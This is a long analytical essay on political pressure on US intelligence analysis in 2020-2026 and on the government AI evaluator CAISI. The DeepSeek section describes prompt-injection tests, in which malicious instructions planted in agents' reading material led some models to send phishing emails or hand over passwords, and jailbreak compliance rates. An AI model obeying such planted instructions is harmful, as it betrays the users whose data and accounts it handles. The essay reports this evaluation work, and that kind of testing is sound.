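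Zulauf found that the trouble began when ODNI officials misdescribed the agencies' assessments and grew into a widespread belief among staff that analysis had lost its objectivity. *Depoliticizing Intelligence*, a commentary in The National Interest, quotes his finding that people had "delayed, distorted or obstructed" analysis of election interference for political reasons or out of concern about policymakers' reactions. According to DCReport's *Internal Intelligence Community Report Names Grenell and Ratcliffe for 'Politicalization'*, Zulauf wrote that John Ratcliffe, the Director of National Intelligence, disagreed with the established view on China and insisted on adding material about it to an assessment. Analysts considered the published result "an outrageous misrepresentation of their analysis".

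Zulauf also found that analysts working on China appeared to hold back information about Chinese meddling because they disagreed with the administration's policies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies*. ICD 203 forbids this as clearly as it forbids interference by officials. The analysts' conduct also resembles the Sihanoukville case, in which some CIA analysts did not want to provide an excuse for expanding a war.

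Part of the dispute was about words. The analysts who worked on Russia had a formal document defining "influence" and "interference", but those who worked on China did not. The Washington Examiner reports that Zulauf found the two groups applied these terms, and the confidence levels attached to them, differently. They could therefore describe similar behaviour by the two governments in different terms. This makes it hard to know how much of the apparent reluctance on China was political and how much came from a stricter definition. The nine tradecraft standards did not prevent the problem, because each group could explain its own reasoning well and still be inconsistent with the other.

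Both sides quoted the parts of Zulauf's report that supported them. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Ratcliffe, in a letter defending his own view of China, cited Zulauf's finding that more than one analyst held the minority view that China had tried to influence the election. Critics quoted the passages about Ratcliffe. Either set of quotations alone would have given a reader a false idea of Zulauf's findings. When the agencies published their final assessment in March 2021, the majority had high confidence that China had not interfered. Unlike the 2002 white paper on Iraq, the assessment included the dissenting view, which was held by the national intelligence officer for cyber issues.

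The ombuds system worked in one important respect, since an ODNI official investigated the head of ODNI and put the findings in writing. Zulauf and his deputy told Ratcliffe in person that he and other leaders had violated the law and the agencies' directives. Zulauf has recalled carrying a signed resignation letter in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Ratcliffe deserves credit for releasing the report unchanged, but the outcome depended on the restraint of the person under investigation. The report reached the Senate two months after the election, too late to correct anything voters had heard.

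Nobody has measured whether analysts face less pressure, or resist it better, than they did before 2007. This would be hard to measure. An official who decides not to pressure an analyst because the ombuds might hear of it leaves no record, and a rise in complaints could mean either that pressure has grown or that analysts trust the ombuds more. ODNI's reviewers can spot a missing dissent in a finished report, but they never see the reports that managers have stopped. The Senate learned about the 2020 case because analysts took a risk by complaining and the ombuds was prepared to lose his job.

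## The analytic standards under political pressure, 2025 and 2026

When Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, he regarded the intelligence agencies as political opponents. On his first day he revoked the security clearances of about fifty former officers who had spoken out about Russian election interference. Over the next two years his appointees dismissed senior analysts and withdrew finished reports. They kept ICD 203 in force and often cited its standards to justify the dismissals and withdrawals.

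### Tren de Aragua

Tren de Aragua is a gang that formed in a Venezuelan prison around 2007 and has since spread across South America and the Caribbean. The new administration wanted to deport suspected members quickly under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, a wartime law that lets the president remove citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. A gang is not a country, so the power appeared to depend on whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang. In late January Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, asked the intelligence agencies whether it was. Curlee, then on the National Security Council staff, passed the question to the National Intelligence Council. She recalls that the question matched the law's conditions almost word for word.

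The council answered on 26 February that the government of Nicolás Maduro did not control the gang. On 15 March Trump invoked the Act anyway and proclaimed that the gang was acting "at the direction, clandestine or otherwise, of the Maduro regime". Five days later The New York Times revealed the council's finding, and the Justice Department opened a leak investigation.

On 24 March Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, emailed the council's acting chairman, Michael Collins, and told him to "rethink" the assessment. Savage, Barnes and Haberman described the emails in The New York Times two months later. Kent wanted a new version by the end of the week that reflected "basic common sense". He argued that flooding the United States with gang members was a hostile act even if Venezuela's government was not specifically directing it. On 3 April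 he wrote that the text needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president.

Rovner's theory fits this sequence closely. In February the White House ignored an unwelcome answer. The known pressure began only after the president had publicly claimed the opposite and a newspaper had published the agencies' finding, which his opponents could use against him.

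Collins agreed to reopen the assessment and accepted some of Kent's edits. But the second version, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), dated 7 April, kept the main judgment that the government was not directing the gang's operations in the United States. Venezuelan police had treated the gang as a threat, and the agencies had not found the messages or payments they would expect if the government were giving it orders. The FBI agreed but added a partial dissent, based on interviews with detained migrants, that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies. The drafters spent half a page explaining how they had weighed such sources, and they also listed developments that might change their minds.

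Kent's defenders say he only wanted to show more of what the agencies knew. *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a similarly innocent explanation: more than a month had passed, and officials had interviewed more migrants. Asking analysts to revisit an assessment in light of new evidence is normal. Kent also had a fair objection to the draft's wording, which he thought implied that the gang had no connections to the government.

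But the FBI had already argued in a January memo that Venezuela was actively helping the gang expand, according to the Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S* (2025), and it had dissented in part from the February assessment. Kent also wanted more about President Biden's border policies, which had no bearing on whether Maduro controlled the gang, and he mentioned protecting the president, which a request for better analysis doesn't need to do. Gabbard's office called Reuters' account of the exchange "false and fabricated", according to NDTV's *Why An Email By US Intel Chief Tulsi Gabbard's Aide*.

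Kent was reportedly pleased with the second version and ordered it declassified. On 5 May the government released it to the Freedom of the Press Foundation under the Freedom of Information Act, and the public could then see that it still contradicted the president. On 13 May Gabbard removed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years' experience. Curlee writes that Collins lost his job because he held firm, but the emails suggest that he compromised on the wording, satisfied the official pressing him, and lost his job anyway once the unchanged finding became public.

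The administration gave several reasons for the removals. *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief* (Klepper, 2025) reports that Gabbard's office said the two had opposed Trump but offered no examples. Officials also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins had been "deliberately undermining" the president's agenda. *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (Colorado Politics, 2025) reports that Gabbard's deputy chief of staff called the pair "Biden holdovers" who had politicized intelligence, and said someone had illegally leaked one of the council's products. By August, ODNI's *Fact Sheet* said Gabbard had removed the council's former leaders for leaking.

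Leaking classified information would be a good reason to dismiss anyone, but it is a separate charge from bias and needs its own evidence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that Gabbard had not told the committee about the removals, and asked for proof of bias by 21 May, according to Landay and Banco of Reuters.

Gabbard also moved the council from CIA premises to her own office's. Two officials told Axios' *Scoop* (2025) that her office had added layers of approval for joint assessments, which slowed publication. Extra review can catch mistakes, but analysts had grounds to see this one as a warning because it came from the office that had just tried to rewrite an assessment for political reasons.

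### The damage to Iran's nuclear sites

In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and Trump declared them "obliterated". An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated less damage than that. After it leaked, the administration rejected it. The agency's director was dismissed later that year. Curlee writes that the administration fired the director for the assessment, but the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *The Trump administration's bias is polluting the integrity of the intelligence community* states only that the dismissal followed it.

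Betts (2025) points out in *The Intelligence Community’s Politicization* that the analysts had labelled their work "preliminary" and "low confidence". These labels meant that policymakers should not rely too heavily on a first look. The president could honestly have set the assessment aside until better evidence arrived, and needed only to say so. If Curlee is right about the motive, an agency head can lose the job even over a properly hedged judgment.

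The removals of 2025 did not stop the National Intelligence Council from delivering bad news. In March 2026 The Washington Post revealed that the council had judged even a large-scale American assault on Iran unlikely to bring down its government. That judgment may never have reached Trump. The administration would not say whether anyone had briefed him on it before he went to war, according to Griffin in *Estimating the estimators*.

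### Standards as grounds for withdrawal

In August 2025 Gabbard closed the council's long-range forecasting unit. Her staff had reviewed the unit's draft report on global trends and found that it broke tradecraft standards. ODNI reported this finding in a fact sheet, and in the same sentence accused the drafters of pushing an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Running counter to the president's priorities does not breach ICD 203, which bars anyone's policy preferences, including the president's, from influencing a judgment.

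The CIA went further on 20 February 2026, when its director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or "substantive revision" of 19 finished reports, saying they had failed to meet tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. Ratcliffe had been Director of National Intelligence in 2021, when he released Zulauf's criticism of him. The CIA (2026) said that the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked the 19 reports after reviewing hundreds from the past decade, and that an internal review led by Ratcliffe's deputy had reached the same conclusion.

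The agency published redacted versions of three of them. One, from 2021, was about women who recruit for violent white extremist groups. Another, from 2015, described pressure on gay and transgender activists in the Middle East and North Africa. The third, from July 2020, during Trump's first term, warned that pandemic shortages of contraceptives threatened economic development in poorer countries.

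Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision. He wrote that he had been sending such reports back for years because "they contain no intelligence". This is a reasonable complaint about priorities, and a CIA director may tell analysts to work on other subjects. But if a report is accurate and well argued, its unimportance is not a reason to retract it.

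Brian O'Neill, a retired intelligence executive who once reviewed the President's Daily Brief, read the three published reports for *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, published in The Contrarian. He found clear judgments with cited evidence and no attempt to tell officials which policy to adopt. The CIA did not say in its announcement which standard any report had broken, so readers could not test O'Neill's opinion against the agency's. They also could not examine the other sixteen reports.

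The choice of reviewers made this worse. The advisory board, under a slightly different name, had proposed the Team B exercise in 1975. Its members now included Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman, and Katie Miller, the wife of Stephen Miller, according to The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026). Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, objected that such judgments belong to intelligence professionals. Outsiders can find real faults, but a board of presidential appointees was a poor choice to certify that the president's critics were wrong about bias.

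The case for withdrawal was stronger in June 2026, when Gabbard's office rescinded two assessments of "anomalous health incidents" (Havana syndrome). American officials abroad had reported headaches, vertigo and other symptoms since 2016, and many of them believed Russia had attacked them with some kind of energy weapon. In 2023 the agencies judged it unlikely that an enemy campaign was responsible, and in January 2025 they judged foreign involvement very unlikely.

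This time ODNI listed specific faults in a memo of 11 June. It accused the drafters of leaving out intelligence that did not fit, suppressing alternative analysis and relying on an ethically flawed medical study. It also accused them of limiting intelligence collection to protect a conclusion based on absence of evidence, according to Lillis, in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*. The last charge is serious because a lack of evidence means little if nobody looked properly. The head of the National Institutes of Health said the 2023 assessment had misrepresented one of his institution's studies.

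The science was also uncertain. An intelligence panel had concluded in 2022 that pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain some cases, and the government later spent more than $10 million on a device that emits pulsed radio waves. But Biden's CIA director, William Burns, had expected to find that Russia was responsible and changed his mind as the evidence failed to appear. His change of mind is hard to reconcile with the House Intelligence Committee chairman's claim that the assessments were "fraudulent".

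People who said they had been injured, and members of Congress who believed them, pressed for the assessments to be withdrawn. *Revoked* (14ymedio, 2026) reports that the House committee had asked for the withdrawal in January. One person who had reported symptoms told Ingber, in *Tulsi Gabbard rescinds the intelligence community's AHI assessments*, that the CIA resisted "to the last minute". Analysts should have been able to answer the memo's complaints in public, though none of this shows that the complaints are false. Gabbard was about to leave office, and it was unclear whether anyone would investigate again.

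### The administration's case

The administration says it was cleaning up agencies that had already been politicized. Zulauf's finding about the China analysts in 2020 gives this claim some support. But the administration relied mainly on the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, which the agencies wrote in December 2016 and published in shortened form the next month.

In May 2025 CIA Director John Ratcliffe asked the agency's analytic directorate to review how the intelligence agencies had produced their assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The reviewers found that the drafters had worked on a very tight schedule, with uneven access to the intelligence and too much involvement by agency heads. These departures from normal practice made it harder to apply rigorous tradecraft, especially to the most disputed judgment, that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to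 help Trump win. *Retconning 'Russiagate'* (DiResta, 2025) explains that the reviewers questioned whether that judgment deserved "high confidence". Agency heads had also included material from the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified allegations about Trump, over the objections of senior analysts.

Most of these are real faults, and some also damaged the Iraq estimate. Drafters who are rushed and watched by their chiefs are less likely to question a conclusion that everyone expects. A high-confidence label on a judgment about a foreign leader's motives always deserves scrutiny.

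According to The Japan Times, the reviewers nevertheless found the overall assessment "defensible" and praised its analytic rigour, but only at the bottom of page seven of eight. Ratcliffe left this out when he released the review. He posted that Obama-era officials had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals — all to get Trump". The Senate Intelligence Committee had earlier endorsed the assessment with bipartisan support, and none of its witnesses reported political pressure to change the findings.

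The administration then went well beyond correcting the record. Gabbard accused former President Obama of a "treasonous conspiracy", and the Justice Department sought a grand jury investigation of former officials, including John Brennan, who ran the CIA in 2016. In August 2025 Gabbard revoked another 37 security clearances, including a respected Russia expert's. Betts thinks the administration's abuses far outweigh any lapses by the agencies. He also expects neither side to persuade the other, because each now distrusts any evidence from its opponents.

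### Raw reports in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Trump claimed in a prime-time address that China had interfered in the 2020 election, and the White House published a large amount of declassified intelligence to support him. The agencies still jointly assessed that China had not tried to affect the result. The release included raw reporting, which consists of source accounts that analysts have not yet weighed against other evidence.

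Curlee objects most strongly to a three-page CIA note stating that China's Communist Party resolved in mid-2018 to defeat Trump. The note has no date, serial number or authoring office, does not describe its sources, and does not use the likelihood language that ICD 203 requires. A more equivocal CIA note on Venezuela in the same release had all of these, so the agency evidently knew how to prepare such a document for the public. Griffin reports that the Associated Press reviewed the declassified material and concluded that it showed the opposite of what Trump claimed.

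The Pentagon's team had bypassed the agencies in much the same way in 2002, but it showed its slides only to senior officials, while in 2026 the president could show unassessed reports to the whole country. He could already have cited a more respectable argument, the dissent on China in the 2021 assessment. That dissent was honest but much less useful for a speech, because the assessment presented it with its reasons and the majority's reply.

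### New leaders at ODNI

Gabbard resigned in May 2026, citing her husband's illness, and left in June. Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, acting director. Pulte soon dismissed the deputy director for mission integration, who oversaw ICD 203 and the ombuds. Curlee and Feinberg (2026) report in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* that he also dismissed at least 21 career staff from the National Intelligence Council. Pulte later announced further cuts of about 30%, though The New York Times doubted that the cuts had gone that far.

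Trump nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor and former financial regulator, as the permanent director, then cancelled his first confirmation hearing. At the hearing held in July, Clayton would not tell senators who had won the 2020 election. The Senate confirmed him later that month, and he took office in early August.

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton has also held the White House's AI portfolio since October. He therefore supervises the analysts who judge foreign AI programmes while helping to make the policies those judgments may undercut. Sherman Kent warned in 1949 against putting analysts under a policy official.

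### How the safeguards performed

The Tren de Aragua finding survived, and the written standards probably helped. Collins would have had to explain any change from the February judgment, and he had little new evidence to justify one. But newspapers had already reported that judgment, so a reversal would have looked like giving in to political pressure whatever the directive required. No one can know whether a secret finding would also have survived.

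The standards did not protect Collins and Langan-Riekhof, because they govern what analysts write and give analysts no job security. Gabbard and Ratcliffe also drew on the standards for respectable language when they withdrew reports. The standards were still useful, because without them O'Neill would have had no agreed test to apply to the CIA's three published reports. But anyone may cite a standard, and ICD 203 doesn't require a director who does so to show the reasoning.

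Recorded dissent worked well on Tren de Aragua. The FBI put its disagreement in the document, the other agencies explained why they distrusted its sources, and readers could see that even the FBI did not think Maduro was directing the gang. Dissent failed on the health incidents if the June 2026 memo is right that drafters suppressed alternative analysis. Recording a dissent also cannot protect its author, and analysts who have watched colleagues lose their clearances may decide not to write one.

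The ombuds is the hardest safeguard to assess, because much of the work is confidential. No report comparable to Zulauf's from 2021 has become public about Tren de Aragua or the CIA's retractions. Even an excellent ombuds could only have recommended a remedy to the leaders who had caused the problem.

Most of the public record came out by other means, the memo through the Freedom of Information Act and the emails through leaks. Neither can reveal analysis that nobody wrote. In July 2026 Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee complained that ODNI had given them one staff briefing on threats to that year's elections and no finished assessment agreed on by all the agencies. There may have been innocent reasons, but producing no assessment is the easiest way to avoid an unwelcome finding, and it leaves no altered text for an ombuds to examine.

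Congress can protect individuals when it wants to. In May 2026 a CIA officer testified to the Senate Homeland Security Committee about an alleged cover-up of the origins of COVID-19. The next day the committee warned Ratcliffe in writing not to retaliate (Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Gabbard was making similar allegations, so she was unlikely to resent the testimony. Protection that depends on a committee's interest in the subject will be least reliable for analysts whose findings embarrass the party in power.

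### Curlee's reforms and the objection to them

Curlee wants Congress to write the analytic standards into law, so that a director could no longer rewrite them alone. She also wants the intelligence committees to receive written reasons for any recall or substantive revision. Under that rule, Ratcliffe could still have withdrawn all 19 reports, but members of both parties would have seen his reasons for each withdrawal.

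She would give the ombuds the legal protections of an inspector general and direct access to the committees. If a director removed the council's chair or one of its senior officers, the director would have to notify Congress in writing, and the ombuds would independently review the decision. Under these rules, Himes would have received, without asking, some of what he had to request in 2025. Any intelligence document released to the public would also have to carry its date and originating office. This modest rule would have exposed the July note as irregular.

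Clearances matter most to individual analysts. Someone who loses one can already appeal to an advisory panel, but the agency head may ignore the panel's decision. Curlee would make that decision binding, and would forbid revoking clearances in bulk from former officials or as punishment for legally protected activity. She also wants a public inquiry like the Senate's 1975 investigation of intelligence abuses, because she thinks no statute will persuade good people to return to agencies they distrust.

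O'Neill proposes something similar in Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, with a review board outside ODNI that analysts could approach directly. Betts suggests fixed terms for the heads of ODNI and the CIA, so that they would not automatically change with the president. He also thinks greater secrecy would calm these disputes, since officials tolerate dissent more easily when it stays out of the newspapers. He may be right about ordinary disagreements, but in the Tren de Aragua case secrecy would have hidden the finding and Kent's attempt to change it.

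Curlee concedes that it is fair to doubt whether any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law. Inspectors general already have the protections she wants for the ombuds, yet in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A president may well ignore a notice rule for the ombuds too.

But some constraints still held. In June 2026 Congress let an important surveillance power expire rather than leave it in Pulte's hands, and pressure from Congress led Trump to nominate Clayton. The government also released the Tren de Aragua memo under an ordinary records law, although its contents embarrassed the president. The release was partly luck, since Kent's decision to declassify the memo helped. Still, a rule seems more likely to survive a hostile executive if Congress is prepared to withhold something the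 president wants, or if career staff apply the rule routinely before senior officials have a reason to stop them.

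## The US government's AI evaluator, 2023 to December 2026

CAISI has fewer legal protections than the intelligence agencies. No statute sets out its duties, and AI companies let it test their models voluntarily. In 2026 the Trump administration dropped CAISI's new director within days, told it to stop publishing test reports, and put another agency in charge of deciding which models the government should see before release. Officials had defensible reasons for some of these decisions but explained very little about them in public.

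### From safety institute to standards centre

The Commerce Department created CAISI, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards but does not enforce them. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

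The Trump administration renamed the evaluator the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In explaining the change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said CAISI would both evaluate and "enhance" American innovation (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). That gave the evaluator a second job, helping the industry it tests. The analysts Pillar describes could tell from speeches which conclusions their superiors would welcome, and CAISI's staff could learn the same from Lutnick's remarks.

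In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name probably changed because Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order.

CAISI kept testing models under all three names. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presents the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The Commerce Department removed its description of the agreements from its website the same month without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

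Voluntary access works well when the company and the evaluator want the same thing. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But a company could stop cooperating if it expected CAISI to conclude that its model was too dangerous to release.

### Staff and money

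Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include a loan. The Associated Press reports $10 million a year, the amount Congress appropriates (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Transformer reports about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of the $10 million that CAISI borrowed from a federal technology fund and is spreading over two years. Unless Congress acts, the budget will fall back to $10 million when the loan runs out.

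The two sources also give different ratios between CAISI's budget and that of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), but the ratios imply similar British budgets. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI, which implies a little under $90 million.

AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. CAISI is small but has a strong technical reputation in Washington, partly because it employs Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The request may be sincere, but an evaluator that depends on a company for access to models should be careful about also needing its help with funding.

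### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's best-known report evaluates models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap, capable systems alarmed Washington in January 2025. That July, Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of how closely they followed the Communist Party's "talking points and censorship". The DeepSeek report, published on 30 September, compared three of the company's models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks, some public and others built by CAISI.

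The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices.

The larger differences were in security. In one test, run in a simulated environment, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow the planted instructions, such as to send phishing emails or hand over a user's passwords. In another test, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's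 models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Lutnick promoted the report himself, announcing that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted. Eric Hartford, a developer who works on open models, replied that the report was a political attack presented as science. He pointed out that CAISI had found no spyware or hidden backdoor. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the files needed to run them, so a company can use them on its own machines without sending anything to China.

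Hartford's objection doesn't make the test results wrong. An agent that obeys instructions planted in an email is dangerous wherever it runs, and other researchers could download the same models and test them. But Lutnick drew a conclusion about foreign AI in general from CAISI's tests of three models from one company. The choice of questions also favoured one side, because CAISI measured how often models repeated Chinese government claims but not how often they repeated misleading American ones. The administration had chosen the subject before testing began, and Curlee lists choosing the questions as one way officials can politicize analysis without ordering anyone to change it.

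The report ranked models against each other and set no threshold at which anyone had to act. Ratios are weak evidence for deciding whether to act, because a twelvefold difference could mean 1% against 12% or 8% against 96%.

Some of CAISI's supporters value it partly because reports like this one serve American policy on China. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones, so that businesses can "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The report may well help businesses do that, but an evaluator with a reputation for serving American policy will find it harder to convince foreign readers when it clears an American model.

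### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. According to most accounts, Burns lost the job after four days, although Mitchell reports that he was still going through the hiring process. The department thanked him and said it had decided to move in a different direction.

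Burns had most recently worked at Anthropic, which was publicly quarreling with the administration. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer writes that the White House stepped in to remove Burns, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic.

Burns had a conflict of interest, because he had just left Anthropic, one of the companies he would be testing. That would have been a respectable reason to choose someone else, or to keep him out of decisions about Anthropic. But the department did not mention a conflict in its statement to Mitchell, and it must have known where Burns had worked when it chose him. If hostility to Anthropic was the reason, CAISI's other staff had grounds to worry about what would happen to anyone who wrote a finding in the company's favour.

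Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, although the department had announced him in April as "the next Director". Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still had none in early November.

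There is less evidence of political interference in Fall's departure than in Burns's. Representative Ro Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. His letter to Lutnick dated 13 August says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House reportedly ousted him (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Officials have confirmed only the resignation.

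### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It opens with praise for the AI industry and a refusal to burden it with regulation. Its third section gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system for reviewing advanced models. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. CISA helps protect civilian agencies and infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies.

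The three agencies must develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. A model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out using this section to create any compulsory licence or permit for new models.

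CAISI does not appear in the order at all. Its parent department has only a small part.

| Task | Who is responsible | The Commerce Department's part |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the classified cyber benchmarks | Treasury, NSA and CISA | They consult it, through NIST's director |
| Determine the threshold for a covered model | The NSA's director | Not among the officials the director must consult |
| Design the voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | They consult it, through NIST's director |
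| Run a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Not among the agencies it must consult |

There are good reasons to involve the NSA. It knows from secret intelligence how real attackers work, and it can keep test questions away from developers, who might otherwise train their models on them. Even Budd, who was defending CAISI, called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class".

But the NSA also wants to use these models. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the agency was using Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview in April, while the Pentagon was calling the company a risk. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the NSA's key role in the new testing programme. The agency would gain early access to more models if it set the threshold low, and it might be slow to condemn a model it relied on. These incentives don't prove that it will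 judge badly, but a testing body with no operations of its own would not have them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for having the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to check for mistakes. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests. These centres already work under contract for the Pentagon, have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money.

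A badly drafted sentence in the order also leaves unclear what the NSA's director decides. It gives the director "such a determination" after an instruction to develop the benchmarks, determine the threshold and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". "Such a determination" most naturally refers to the threshold, but Budd read it as also letting the director decide when to share assessments. On that reading, the NSA would control what researchers learn as well as the judgment itself.

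### The halt to publication

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's article, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

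The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That risk is a serious reason for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same. It is a weaker reason for withholding everything, because CAISI could have published its overall judgment, its confidence in that judgment and a general description of the tests. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that "numerous agencies" were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

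Officials may also have been competing for control of the work. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal called the order a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and stopping a rival's reports would have been one way to enforce the order.

The halt was not complete. In July NIST posted on its website a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In October the company Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark through its partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* (2026).

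If the government published reports on Chinese models but withheld those on American ones, readers would get a lopsided picture even if every report were accurate. The Kimi K3 assessment fits that pattern. But Khanna complained, citing reports, that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan had asked for that work. This doesn't fit the pattern, because an administration that simply wanted to embarrass China would have kept publishing those results.

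Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In August Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal of Burns, the blocked reports and the missing web page. Both Budd and Khanna wanted the public to know more about Chinese models.

### The unpublished framework

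The White House settled its voluntary framework with the companies in early August and decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry do not know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners will be. Officials had still not released it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

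People briefed on White House meetings leaked some of the framework's contents to Axios. They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, so it would not apply to DeepSeek or Kimi K3. The government can test open models without anyone's permission once they are public, but by then it is too late to delay their release.

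Secret thresholds are harder to defend than secret test questions. An official can clear a favoured company's model by raising a secret threshold, without changing the test results. Officials can also declare a disfavoured company's model a "national security risk", and nobody outside can check that decision against a definition. OpenAI's published thresholds also leave room for argument, but anyone can read them.

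The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that had made the Tren de Aragua memo public. The group reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Cairncross, one of the officials who had stopped CAISI's reports, runs the office withholding the new rules.

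In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary safety pact. By early November the administration had not said how it would check their compliance.

### Reporting to the White House

In October a senior Commerce official told The Information that six months earlier, about when Burns lost the job, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross from the White House to help manage CAISI. The administration now planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions.

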